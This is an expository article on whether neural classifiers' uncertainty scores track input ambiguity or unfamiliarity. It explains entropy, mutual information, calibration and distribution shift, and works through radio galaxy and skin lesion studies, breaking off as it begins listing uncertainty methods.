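# Does a classifier's uncertainty follow how hard an input is, or how unfamiliar it is?

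## What it means for uncertainty to follow difficulty

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for each class. Predictive uncertainty is any number computed from these probabilities that should be higher when the prediction should be trusted less. A hospital could use it to decide which automatic diagnoses a doctor should review. But a prediction can be untrustworthy because the input is hard to classify or because it is unlike the data the network learned from, and a single number does not show which.

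A network trained to read digits on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten numerals, might be shown a smudged 4 whose top has almost closed, so that it could as well be a 9. Such digits are common in handwriting. The best possible answer is "a 4 or a 9", and a million more training digits would not improve on it. The same network might also be shown a photograph of a shoe, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The network cannot answer "none of these", so it still spreads its probability over the digits, but nothing in its training determined how.

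Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment very close to this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on MNIST with artificially ambiguous digits added, and used small grey images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of a single network's output (defined below) separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. For the same clothing image, however, the entropy could be low, high or anything in between, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data was used. In this small setting, a common uncertainty score followed difficulty but did not reliably follow unfamiliarity.

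### Confidence, entropy and disagreement

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score z(c) for each class c. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σₖ exp z(k)

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the one for the predicted class. It rises quickly with the predicted class's lead in raw score because softmax exponentiates the scores. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as the baseline score for detecting untrustworthy predictions. They also found that their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so the score should not be read as the probability that a prediction is correct.

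Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. Calculated with natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and its maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. A ten-class network that splits its probability evenly between the digits 4 and 9 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, well below the maximum of 2.303.

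To get further than this, researchers need several versions of the model. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout makes do with one network and switches off a random part of it on each of several passes. Bayesian networks draw their weights from a learned probability distribution. Whatever the method, the result is M sets of probabilities p₁ to p_M with average p̄, and the entropy of the average splits in two:

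H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input and would remain even with more training data. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain I as the information about the model's parameters that one would gain by learning the input's true label. If all members already agree, learning the label gives no information about which of them is better.

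Two classes and two members are enough to see how the split works.

| Member A | Member B | Confidence of the average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

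When both members answer (0.5, 0.5), they agree that the two classes are equally likely, so all of the 0.693 nats of predictive entropy is average entropy. The smudged 4 is an example, as is Smith and Gal's image that could be a 1 or a 7. When one member is 99% sure of one class and the other is 99% sure of the opposite, the average is again (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is again 0.693. But each member alone has an entropy of only −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056, which leaves 0.637 for mutual information. Softmax confidence and predictive entropy are the same in both situations, so they can't be used to tell them apart.

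The row with 0.7 and 0.3 shows a known weakness of mutual information. The members prefer opposite classes, but the mutual information is only 0.082 because each member is also unsure. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), reports this criticism from Wimmer and colleagues, who showed that mutual information can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when members spread their probability across classes but still disagree.

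In the last row, both members assign high probability to the same class, so every measure in the table is low even if that class is wrong. Adding mutual information does not help detect such an error because, as Smith and Gal point out, it can never exceed the predictive entropy.

The words aleatoric and epistemic also suggest a firmer distinction than the formula provides. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. A 4 that looks like a 9 on a coarse scan can't be resolved from the scan alone, but the ambiguity may disappear if the pen's movement is recorded as well. The problem is worse for the shoe, because aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the label probabilities p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x), and Mukhoti and colleagues note that this expression has no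 meaning where p(x), the chance of ever meeting such an input, is zero. One can still compute an average entropy for the shoe, but there is no true ambiguity for it to estimate.

Under good conditions, each part of the split measures what its name suggests. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a one-dimensional toy problem. The entropy of a single network was reliably high only where the two classes overlapped, while the mutual information of the five was high only away from the training data. Predictive entropy was high in both places.

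### Who decides which inputs are hard

"Hard" needs a standard, and the choice of standard affects the result more than one might expect.

Some researchers identify difficult inputs by whether experts were unsure how to label them. Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, used a catalogue in which astronomers had sorted galaxies by eye and flagged each decision as confident or uncertain. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, set apart 3,289 images of skin lesions because the institutions that supplied them had recorded the diagnosis as indeterminate. Where many people have labelled the same input, researchers can use their disagreement instead. If six of ten annotators write "4" and four write "9", the human labels have an entropy of 0.673 nats,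 which can be compared with the model's entropy.

Researchers can also make inputs difficult by design. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input truly ambiguous if P(c|x) is above zero for more than one class c, where P is the true probability, not a model's estimate. They then generate images that meet this definition. It excludes mislabelled images, which have one correct class but the wrong recorded label, and invalid images, which have no correct class. All three kinds are hard to tell apart using only the network.

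By the remaining standard, an input is hard if several trained classifiers get it wrong. Koole and colleagues also used this standard, counting how many of their five methods misclassified each lesion. They call it circular to score a method against a difficulty grade it helped set, so they used only the other four to grade difficulty for each method. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because all five methods share the same underlying network design and training images. They therefore put more weight on the lesions that the data sources had labeled indeterminate.

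Circularity can push the result in either direction. If a researcher picks as hard the inputs on which the tested model has high entropy, uncertainty is higher on the hard set by definition. Picking the inputs with the highest loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, can instead produce a hard set with low uncertainty, because the usual loss for classifiers is largest for confident mistakes. In a small example in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020), the worst tenth of the data for a linear classifier consisted of misclassified points far from the line between the classes, where such a classifier is most confident.

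A model's predictive entropy can be high on images that are not ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images with the highest predictive entropy in the 10,000-image MNIST test set, looking for digits that a person might read in more than one way. They found 18 candidates and judged only a few of those clearly ambiguous. Of the other 282, some were not valid digits and others were ordinary digits that the network did not classify confidently. They acknowledge that the judgement was subjective, but no plausible difference in judgement would make all 300 ambiguous. They make a related objection to the ambiguous digits of Mukhoti and colleagues, who had filtered generated images with uncertainty techniques. Such a filter can make the resulting set unusually easy or hard for whichever score a later researcher tests on it.

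A standard that does not depend on the tested model avoids these problems, so it suits this question better. But human doubt measures what is hard for people looking at a picture, and a network may find some of those inputs easy and struggle with others that no person would hesitate about. Difficulty also takes more than one form. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) argues for distinguishing several, and warns that models which treat difficulty as one-dimensional will probably give less weight to examples from rare subgroups. An example that seems hard because the training data contained few like it is also partly unfamiliar.

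### Selecting hard inputs changes the distribution

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the training data. Two kinds matter here, covariate shift and unseen-class shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different or appear in different proportions, but the classes and the correct labels stay the same. Formally, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, a definition that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira in 2000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of typed characters in place of handwritten ones and cartoons in place of photographs. In unseen-class shift, which the same paper calls semantic shift, the test data includes inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier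 of cats and dogs. The shoe is another example of unseen-class shift.

It would be convenient if a hard test set involved no shift at all. It always does. Let p(x) be the distribution from which the source produces inputs, and let w(x) be the chance that an input x gets into the hard set. Then the hard set has the distribution

q(x) ∝ w(x) p(x)

and unless w is the same for every input, q differs from p. If one digit in ten is ambiguous and the hard set holds the ambiguous ones only, they are ten times as common there as in the source, and clear digits have vanished. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists selection bias among the ordinary causes of covariate shift, and the correction that it studies uses this same ratio of test density to training density. Subbaswamy and colleagues say outright that the subpopulation with the highest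 expected loss is a sample from a shifted distribution. It is a case of covariate shift when the selection looks only at the inputs.

The effect is large enough to matter in practice. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that sets an uncertainty threshold to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The researchers grouped questions by subject and difficulty, then changed the proportions of the groups. With a single threshold for all groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

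So "in-distribution but harder" can mean that the source also produces such inputs, only less often, but it cannot mean "from the same distribution". *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) treats a subpopulation as a component of a mixture, and treating the hard inputs this way gives a usable bound. If they make up a share a of the source's inputs, then p(x) is at least a·q(x), where p is the distribution of the source and q that of the hard set. No input can therefore be more than 1/a times as common in the hard set as in the source. If one in ten of the source's inputs is an ambiguous digit, the limit is 10. For the shoe there is no limit, because a source of handwritten digits never produces one. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a medical example of the same boundary. In their example, reweighting records from an emergency department cannot show how a model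 will behave in intensive care, where things happen that cannot happen in an emergency department.

Hard inputs may also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to difficulty. When Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the patients on whom a diagnostic model did worst, the group they found had a markedly different age distribution from the full sample. Higher uncertainty in such a group might reflect age rather than difficulty. They therefore held chosen variables fixed during the selection, which kept the age distribution unchanged. This works for recorded variables. For photographs, it is much less clear what to hold fixed, and researchers have had to find other ways to check whether two test sets are alike.

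Selecting inputs by failure changes p(y|x) as well as p(x), because the selection depends on the label as well as the input. If a model reads a set of similar smudged digits as 4, when half are really 4s and half are 9s, only those labelled 9 count as failures. Digits that look like this are therefore always labelled 9 in the hard set, so the shift is no longer a pure covariate shift.

Hard inputs can come from the same source as the training data and still be of a kind the model never trained on. Mohan and colleagues trained only on galaxies with a confident label, and Koole and colleagues removed the indeterminate lesions before training. Mohan and colleagues say that their uncertain galaxies can be regarded as draws from the same data-generating distribution as the confident ones. But the model never learned from such inputs, so they may be somewhat new to it as well as hard. These sets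 still count here as harder in-distribution sets, because they share the training data's source and classes, but results on them may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

### Three test sets

The basic experiment compares a classifier's uncertainty on an ordinary test set, a harder set from the same source, and a shifted set. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, the harder set might contain smudged handwriting, and the shifted set clearly printed digits in a new typeface. If uncertainty follows difficulty alone, it rises on the smudged digits but not on the printed ones, which are unfamiliar but easy. If it follows unfamiliarity alone, the reverse happens. It may well rise on both, in which case the sizes of the two increases are worth comparing. The experiment needs the harder set because shifted inputs may also be harder, so a rise on them could come from difficulty or unfamiliarity.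 The shifted set shows whether uncertainty rises as much for inputs that are merely unusual.

Unseen classes are an awkward choice for the third set. Their inputs are unfamiliar, but it makes little sense to call them hard when none of the labels the classifier can assign is right. They are useful for testing out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input came from a distribution other than the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel stated this as a separate problem from misclassification detection, which uses the score to tell a model's wrong predictions from its right ones. According to Li and colleagues, a classifier's uncertainty indicates whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, while OOD detection is about whether the input belongs to the known distribution at all.

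The usual measure for comparing two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. If two hard inputs score 0.6 and 0.3 and two ordinary ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the hard input scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows that OOD detection and misclassification detection use the same formula and differ only in the label that sorts inputs into groups. Interpreting an AUROC therefore requires knowing which groups it compares. Comparing wrong with right predictions has limits as evidence about difficulty.

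A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a user discards the most uncertain predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, and risk is the error rate among them. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 predictions, and 7 of them are among the 20 most uncertain. Discarding those 20 gives 80% coverage and leaves 3 errors in 80 predictions, a risk of 3.75%. Discarding 20 at random would leave the risk at about 10%. A lower area under the curve (AURC) is better, but AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty identifies errors, so a more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its uncertainty is uninformative.

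A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is commonly measured by the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the result depends on how wide the bins are. Calibration is also independent of how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for finding errors is 0.5. Confidence can also rank inputs well when it is badly calibrated. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on noise images, average confidence was 91% even though the images had no correct class, which is very poor calibration. The AUROC between real digits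 and noise was still 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

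## Radio galaxies that astronomers were unsure how to classify

Astronomers have compiled a harder in-distribution set without using any network. It consists of radio galaxies that they could not classify with confidence. A radio galaxy has a black hole at its centre that drives out jets of charged particles, which glow at radio wavelengths, often far beyond the galaxy's stars. The Fanaroff-Riley scheme, proposed in 1974, sorts these galaxies by where the glow is brightest. A galaxy is an FRI if its brightest regions lie less than halfway from the centre to the edge of the emission, and an FRII if they lie further out. A typical FRI fades outwards from its core, while a typical FRII ends in two bright lobes.

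### The galaxies and their flags

MiraBest is a public collection of 1,256 images of radio galaxies from the FIRST sky survey. Porter and Scaife (2023) built it from a 2017 catalogue by the astronomers Miraghaei and Best, who supplied the classes and the Confident or Uncertain flags. A few galaxies are Hybrids, which look like an FRI on one side and an FRII on the other.

| Class | Confident | Uncertain |
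|---|---|---|
| FRI | 397 | 194 |
| FRII | 436 | 195 |
| Hybrid | 19 | 15 |

Porter and Scaife attribute the astronomers' doubts to the limits of the surveys, which could not always resolve fine structure or detect faint emission. In that respect, an Uncertain galaxy is like the smudged 4 on a coarse scan.

The flag is an imperfect guide to how hard an image is for a network, because Miraghaei and Best also used a second survey, NVSS, while networks trained on MiraBest receive only the FIRST image. Buatthaisong, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *Radio Galaxy Zoo* that NVSS is less sharp than FIRST but picks up faint, spread-out emission better. A galaxy that was clear to the astronomers may therefore be ambiguous in the network's input.

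### A network trained only on Confident galaxies

Mohan and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on 584 Confident FRIs and FRIIs and used another 145 for tuning. They then tested it on 104 other Confident galaxies, 49 Uncertain ones and 30 Hybrids, passing each image through the network 200 times and drawing new weights each time. The network had only two output classes, FRI and FRII, so its predictive entropy could not exceed 0.693 nats.

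Predictive entropy, mutual information and average entropy were all higher on the Uncertain galaxies than on the Confident ones. Median predictive entropy rose within both the FRIs and the FRIIs, so a different mix of classes does not explain the increase. The Hybrids scored higher still, with a median predictive entropy 0.5 nats above that of the Confident galaxies. For scale, an 80/20 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.5 nats.

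Individual galaxies did not always follow this order. The four Confident galaxies with the highest predictive entropy reached 0.67 to 0.69 nats, close to the entropy of a coin toss, although the astronomers had been sure how to classify them. Their mutual information was between 0.14 and 0.27 nats, and the remaining 0.40 to 0.55 nats was average entropy. Under the usual interpretation, most of their uncertainty therefore came from ambiguity in the image.

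The opposite case was a galaxy labelled FRII that the network classified as FRI with a predictive entropy of only 0.10 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the wrong class. The mutual information was 0.02, so the 200 passes agreed on the mistake. Mohan and colleagues note that the galaxy has extra bright components and that its label is somewhat ambiguous. They chose it as an illustration, so it shows that confident misclassifications can occur among these galaxies, but not how often.

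Mohan and colleagues plot the distributions of the scores but do not give an AUROC. The samples are small, so a modest difference between Confident and Uncertain galaxies could be due to chance. With 104 galaxies in one group and 49 in the other, scores unrelated to the flag would still produce AUROCs between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of samples. The agreement between the three measures adds little evidence, because all three are calculated from the same 200 outputs. The gap between Confident galaxies and Hybrids is much too large to be due to chance.

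Hybrids, however, are a poor choice for the shifted set in the basic experiment. They are unfamiliar because they belong to neither of the network's classes, and ambiguous because they combine features of both, so we would expect high uncertainty on them whether it follows unfamiliarity or difficulty. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that hybrids could be called out-of-distribution, but treat them as in-distribution because they are radio galaxies with features of both known classes.

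Among the Hybrids, the pattern was reversed, and those the astronomers had classified confidently had higher mutual information than the doubtful ones. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the doubtful Hybrids looked more like the training data because they were closer to an ordinary FRI or FRII. If so, disagreement between passes followed distance from the two known classes rather than the astronomers' doubt. The same could be true of the Uncertain FRIs and FRIIs, which may differ from the clear examples in the training set. But the two groups of Hybrids contained only 30 galaxies in total.

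### Withholding hard inputs makes them unfamiliar

These results are about difficulty only to the extent that the Uncertain galaxies resemble the training data. Mohan and Scaife (2021) claimed that both kinds of galaxy come from the same data-generating distribution in *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification*, a short early version of the study. The claim has some support, since all the images came from the same survey and the catalogue applied the same limits on distance and brightness to every galaxy. In the processed training images, Porter and Scaife report a mean pixel value of 0.0031 for both groups, with standard deviations of 0.0350 for Confident and 0.0356 for Uncertain galaxies. But these figures pool all pixels, so they would barely change if the galaxies had different shapes.

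Buatthaisong and colleagues note that Uncertain galaxies are generally fainter, in both peak and total brightness, but not significantly smaller. The network does not receive brightness directly, because Porter and Scaife rescaled every image so that its brightest pixel has the same value. But faintness can still change a galaxy's apparent shape, because before rescaling, Porter and Scaife set every pixel below three times the noise level to zero. For example, lobes at five times the noise would remain in the image, but in an otherwise identical galaxy half as bright, the lobes would be at 2.5 times the noise and disappear, leaving only the core.

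Faintness is therefore probably one reason the galaxies are hard to classify, whereas the age difference that Subbaswamy and colleagues found among their hardest patients may have had nothing to do with difficulty. Faintness may also make the Uncertain images look different from the Confident ones. Comparing galaxies of equal brightness would show how much of the extra uncertainty remains.

The more serious problem is that the network never trained on Uncertain galaxies. Let w(x) be the chance that astronomers flag a galaxy like x as Uncertain, and let a be the share of all galaxies with that flag. Among the FRIs and FRIIs in MiraBest, a is 389/1,222, or 0.32. If the training data included both kinds, x would be w(x)/a times as common in the Uncertain set as in the training data. This ratio can never exceed 1/a, which is 3.1. If the training data includes only Confident galaxies, the ratio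 becomes

[w(x) / (1 − w(x))] × [(1 − a) / a]

and it has no upper limit, because 1 − w(x) can be as small as one likes.

| Chance that astronomers flag such a galaxy as Uncertain | Ratio if training includes all galaxies | Ratio if training includes only Confident galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 3.1 | 212 |

Withholding the Uncertain examples from training makes little difference for a galaxy that astronomers would be unsure about half the time. But a galaxy they would be unsure about 99 times out of 100 is 212 times as common in the Uncertain test set as in the Confident training set. Withholding hard inputs therefore also makes them less familiar to the classifier, especially the hardest ones, and no change to the test set can undo this.

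Training only on clear galaxies also leaves out the examples that would teach the network what ambiguity looks like. If half of a group of similar images are labelled FRI and half FRII, the usual training loss is lowest when the network outputs (0.5, 0.5) for all of them. Mukhoti and colleagues included ambiguous digits in their training data, so their networks could learn to give such outputs. A network trained only on clear galaxies has to extrapolate. Its output may change gradually between a clear FRI and a clear FRII or jump abruptly from one class to the other, and the labels do little to determine which. Its average entropy on a doubtful galaxy is therefore partly a by-product of training rather than a learned estimate of ambiguity.

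For these reasons, the rise in both parts of the entropy does not show what caused it. The 2021 version presents the Uncertain galaxies as a test of epistemic uncertainty, while Mohan and colleagues allow in 2022 that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may both be present, which is easier to defend. Training the same network again with the other 340 Uncertain FRIs and FRIIs included could help separate the two. If mutual information on the 49 test galaxies then fell to the Confident level while average entropy stayed high, the original rise in mutual information would have been due mostly to unfamiliarity, and the rise in average entropy mostly to ambiguity.

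Training a Bayesian network balances fitting the data against keeping the weights close to a distribution chosen in advance. With the standard balance, accuracy stayed at around 55%, so Mohan and colleagues reduced the influence of that distribution to a hundredth of its standard level. This tends to narrow the range of weights that the network draws from, which reduces the disagreement between passes. The size of the mutual information therefore depends partly on a setting chosen to improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that they needed this setting because the training labels had been selected too carefully, but they could not test this directly without the individual astronomers' labels.

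### Galaxies from another telescope

Completing the basic experiment requires galaxies that are unfamiliar but not especially hard. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) tested networks, again trained only on Confident galaxies, on two shifted sets. The first contains 117 FRIs and FRIIs from MIGHTEE, a survey with the MeerKAT telescope, whose images differ from those of FIRST in resolution and sensitivity. Five experts agreed on the labels. The shift in this set is mainly a covariate shift. The second contains 104 galaxies from GalaxyMNIST, a collection of images from optical telescopes. These galaxies show entirely different features and have their own classes, so this is an unseen-class shift.

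The comparison covers five ways of obtaining several versions of a network. Three are deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, which the 2022 study used. The fourth, a Laplace approximation, varies only the weights of the last layer. The fifth, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, explores the possible weights by simulating the motion of a particle, and comes closest to an exact Bayesian answer. It also needs by far the most computing time: 170 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 40 minutes on one for variational inference.

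Mohan and Scaife scored the galaxies by energy, which they computed from the raw scores z(c) and averaged over the versions of the network:

E = −ln Σ exp z(c)

Unfamiliar inputs should have higher energy. Entropy depends only on the differences between the raw scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. Raw scores of (5, 5) and (0, 0) both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and an entropy of 0.693 nats, but their energies are −5.69 and −0.69. A galaxy that is ambiguous but familiar could therefore have high entropy and low energy.

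Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference separated the optical galaxies well from the Confident ones. With the other three methods, the two sets overlapped considerably. Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also clearly separated the MIGHTEE galaxies.

Mohan and Scaife (2025) reproduce that success in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, and point out that the MIGHTEE galaxies had lower energy than the Confident test galaxies, although they came from an unfamiliar telescope. A rule that flags high energy would have rated them as more familiar than galaxies from the training survey. Mohan and Scaife explain that MIGHTEE contains the same types of object as the training data, which would explain energies similar to those of the Confident galaxies, but not lower ones.

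The 2025 study also tried a new optimiser for variational inference. The resulting networks had the lowest average calibration error of any method the group had tried. They still separated the optical galaxies but could not reliably detect the MIGHTEE ones, so good calibration on familiar galaxies evidently does not guarantee that a network will recognise images from a new telescope as unfamiliar.

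Neither study includes the Uncertain galaxies. The two experiments also use different scores, entropy for the doubtful galaxies and energy for the shifted ones, so their results can't show whether astronomers' doubt or a new telescope raised uncertainty more. In 2024 Mohan and Scaife also chose not to report mutual information and average entropy, because they considered both hard to interpret with so few galaxies, and they cited criticism by Wimmer and colleagues. The 2022 results also call for caution because they come from a single trained network. When Mohan and Scaife repeated variational inference from ten random starts, the standard deviation of its calibration error was about half the mean.

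### When doubtful galaxies are part of the training data

Buatthaisong and colleagues partly removed the confound. They started with a network that had already trained, without labels, on images from the Radio Galaxy Zoo catalogue. They then trained it further on Confident MiraBest galaxies ten times, each time with a different random start for the final layer. When they applied the ten versions to 14,375 Radio Galaxy Zoo galaxies, disagreements were most concentrated among small, faint galaxies and near the boundary between FRI and FRII. Because the network had already trained on images of this kind, unfamiliarity alone is a less likely explanation than in the 2022 study.

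A second catalogue, based on a different telescope and a different algorithm, includes 513 of these galaxies. Whether the two catalogues agree on a galaxy's class gives an outside measure of how hard it is to classify. The ten versions disagreed on about 14% of galaxies where the catalogues agreed and about 20% where the catalogues differed. This difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be chance. Part of it may also not reflect ambiguity, since a galaxy can look different at the second telescope's lower radio frequency.

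*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) went further and included Uncertain galaxies and Hybrids in the labelled training data. The researchers also collected 4,641 new classifications of the MiraBest images from eight astronomers, who chose between FRI, FRII and Hybrid. Including the original label, each image had an average of 4.7 votes. They used the majority vote for training and reserved an eighth of the galaxies for testing.

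The network was right on 92% of the Confident test galaxies and 76% of the Uncertain ones. Withholding cannot explain this gap, so it is better evidence than the 2022 study that the Uncertain galaxies are also hard for a network. But the test set contained only about 50 of them, so the 76% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. The labels also matter. A second network, trained on the original labels and with no data set aside for calibration, was right on 98% and 91%, a 7-point gap that could be chance. Porter and Scaife cite an older result with a similar gap, 92% accuracy on Confident galaxies and 84% on a test set that included Uncertain ones.

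Walls and colleagues measured uncertainty by conformal set size. Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The researchers set aside some labelled images for calibration and gave each a score of one minus the softmax probability of its true class, which is large when the network did badly. For a new image, they computed this score for every class and included in the set each class whose score was not unusually large compared with the calibration scores.

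Suppose this procedure includes every class with a probability above 0.2 in an image's set. An image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a set of one class, and an image with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets a set of two. A larger set means higher uncertainty. A galaxy that astronomers were unsure about has no clear true class to use in the calibration, so Walls and colleagues drew its label at random from the astronomers' votes 100 times. If three astronomers vote FRI and one votes FRII, about a quarter of the draws are FRII.

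With three classes, the set size can only be one, two or three, and here it was very sensitive to the chosen coverage. Almost every set contained one class at 84% coverage, but at 85% a significant share contained two or three, and the sets for some galaxies went straight from one class to three. Walls and colleagues chose 87%.

Set size had a correlation of only 0.30 with the entropy of the astronomers' votes and 0.15 with the predictive entropy of the 2024 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network. The second figure is barely distinguishable from zero in a test set of this size. A finer measure, based on the coverage at which a set grows from one class to two, gave similar correlations of 0.26 and 0.21, respectively. Walls and colleagues do not report the correlation between the astronomers' votes and the network's predictive entropy, which would bear most directly on difficulty. Little can be inferred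 about it from the other two correlations, because both are weak.

They conclude that the two methods capture different aspects of uncertainty, and argue that predictive entropy has no way to account for human ambiguity. This is too strong as a general claim, because a network trained on conflicting labels for similar images can learn to divide its probability between classes. The claim fits this network better, because the network was trained only on Confident galaxies.

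The votes are also an imperfect record of doubt. Several astronomers said they chose FRII whenever poor resolution made the shape ambiguous, partly because only the most luminous sources remain detectable at great distances, and those are more often FRIIs. If four unsure astronomers all choose FRII, the vote entropy is zero, the same as for a galaxy whose class nobody doubts. The average vote entropy was 0.25 for galaxies with an FRII majority and 0.40 for those with an FRI majority, which is consistent with this habit. The habit probably weakened the correlation with set size, and it may have put wrong labels on some galaxies, which would help explain the 76% accuracy.

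The 2017 flag is less prone to this problem, because an astronomer who defaults to FRII can still mark the decision as Uncertain. Walls and colleagues similarly propose that annotators in future surveys state their confidence in each label.

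## Skin lesions that clinicians could not call benign or malignant

Dermatology provides a much larger set of hard inputs than radio astronomy. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of skin lesion images, most of them taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures just below the skin's surface. Koole and colleagues used 92,092 of these images from 18 sources, counting a large group of anonymous contributions as one source. They set aside the 3,289 lesions that the archive lists as indeterminate, meaning neither benign nor malignant, and divided the other 88,803 into training, validation and test sets. The test set has 5,920 images, about 70% of them benign, as in training. Chance cannot explain a clear difference in average uncertainty between groups this large, though it might have for the 49 Uncertain galaxies.

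### What the archive means by indeterminate

Koole and colleagues describe the indeterminate lesions as ones that even clinicians struggle to call benign or malignant. No network was used to choose them. But the "indeterminate" label is based on the diagnosis, and a doctor can be quite sure of the diagnosis. According to ISIC Archive's *Data Record Description* (2024), contributors supply a specific diagnosis and ISIC derives the top-level category from it. The indeterminate category includes actinic keratosis (a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer), its equivalent on the lip, and a set of atypical growths of pigment cells, with names such as "melanocytic tumor of uncertain malignant potential".

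Doubt about the pigment-cell growths remains even after a biopsy. ISIC Archive's *ISIC_0013324*, an atypical growth on the thigh of a 25-year-old, is still indeterminate although a pathologist examined the tissue. By contrast, ISIC Archive's *ISIC_0028558*, an actinic keratosis on the face of a 75-year-old man, was also confirmed under the microscope, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone was unsure what it was. It is indeterminate only because the diagnosis itself lies between benign and malignant.

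Experts do not fully agree on which diagnoses belong in that middle category. In *International Skin Imaging Collaboration-Designated Diagnoses (ISIC-DX)*, Scope, Liopyris and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to vote on 379 diagnostic terms and their categories. In the first round, 6 of the 13 indeterminate terms did not reach the required agreement of more than 75%, compared with about one in twenty benign and malignant terms.

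Networks trained on actinic keratosis can correctly classify cases that dermatologists get wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs to distinguish eight diagnoses, including actinic keratosis. For a comparison with dermatologists, they picked ten actinic keratoses that all five designs had classified correctly. The majority vote of six dermatologists was right on only three of them. Koole and colleagues' networks, however, never trained on an actinic keratosis under any label, so for them such a lesion is more like a Hybrid galaxy, which belongs to neither known class, than an FRI that astronomers were unsure about. Reporting uncertainty separately for the keratoses and the pigment-cell growths would help show how much of any increase came from diagnoses absent from training.

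### Five methods on the same network design

All the networks share one design, EfficientNet-B3, and had already trained on everyday photographs. Each has two output layers, or heads. One separates malignant from non-malignant lesions, and the other chooses between five classes: benign, melanoma, two groups of other malignant lesions, and "other". Koole and colleagues compared a plain softmax network with five ways of measuring uncertainty. Two of them, Monte Carlo dropout with five passes and Deep Ensembles of five networks, also featured in the radio galaxy studies. The other three are:

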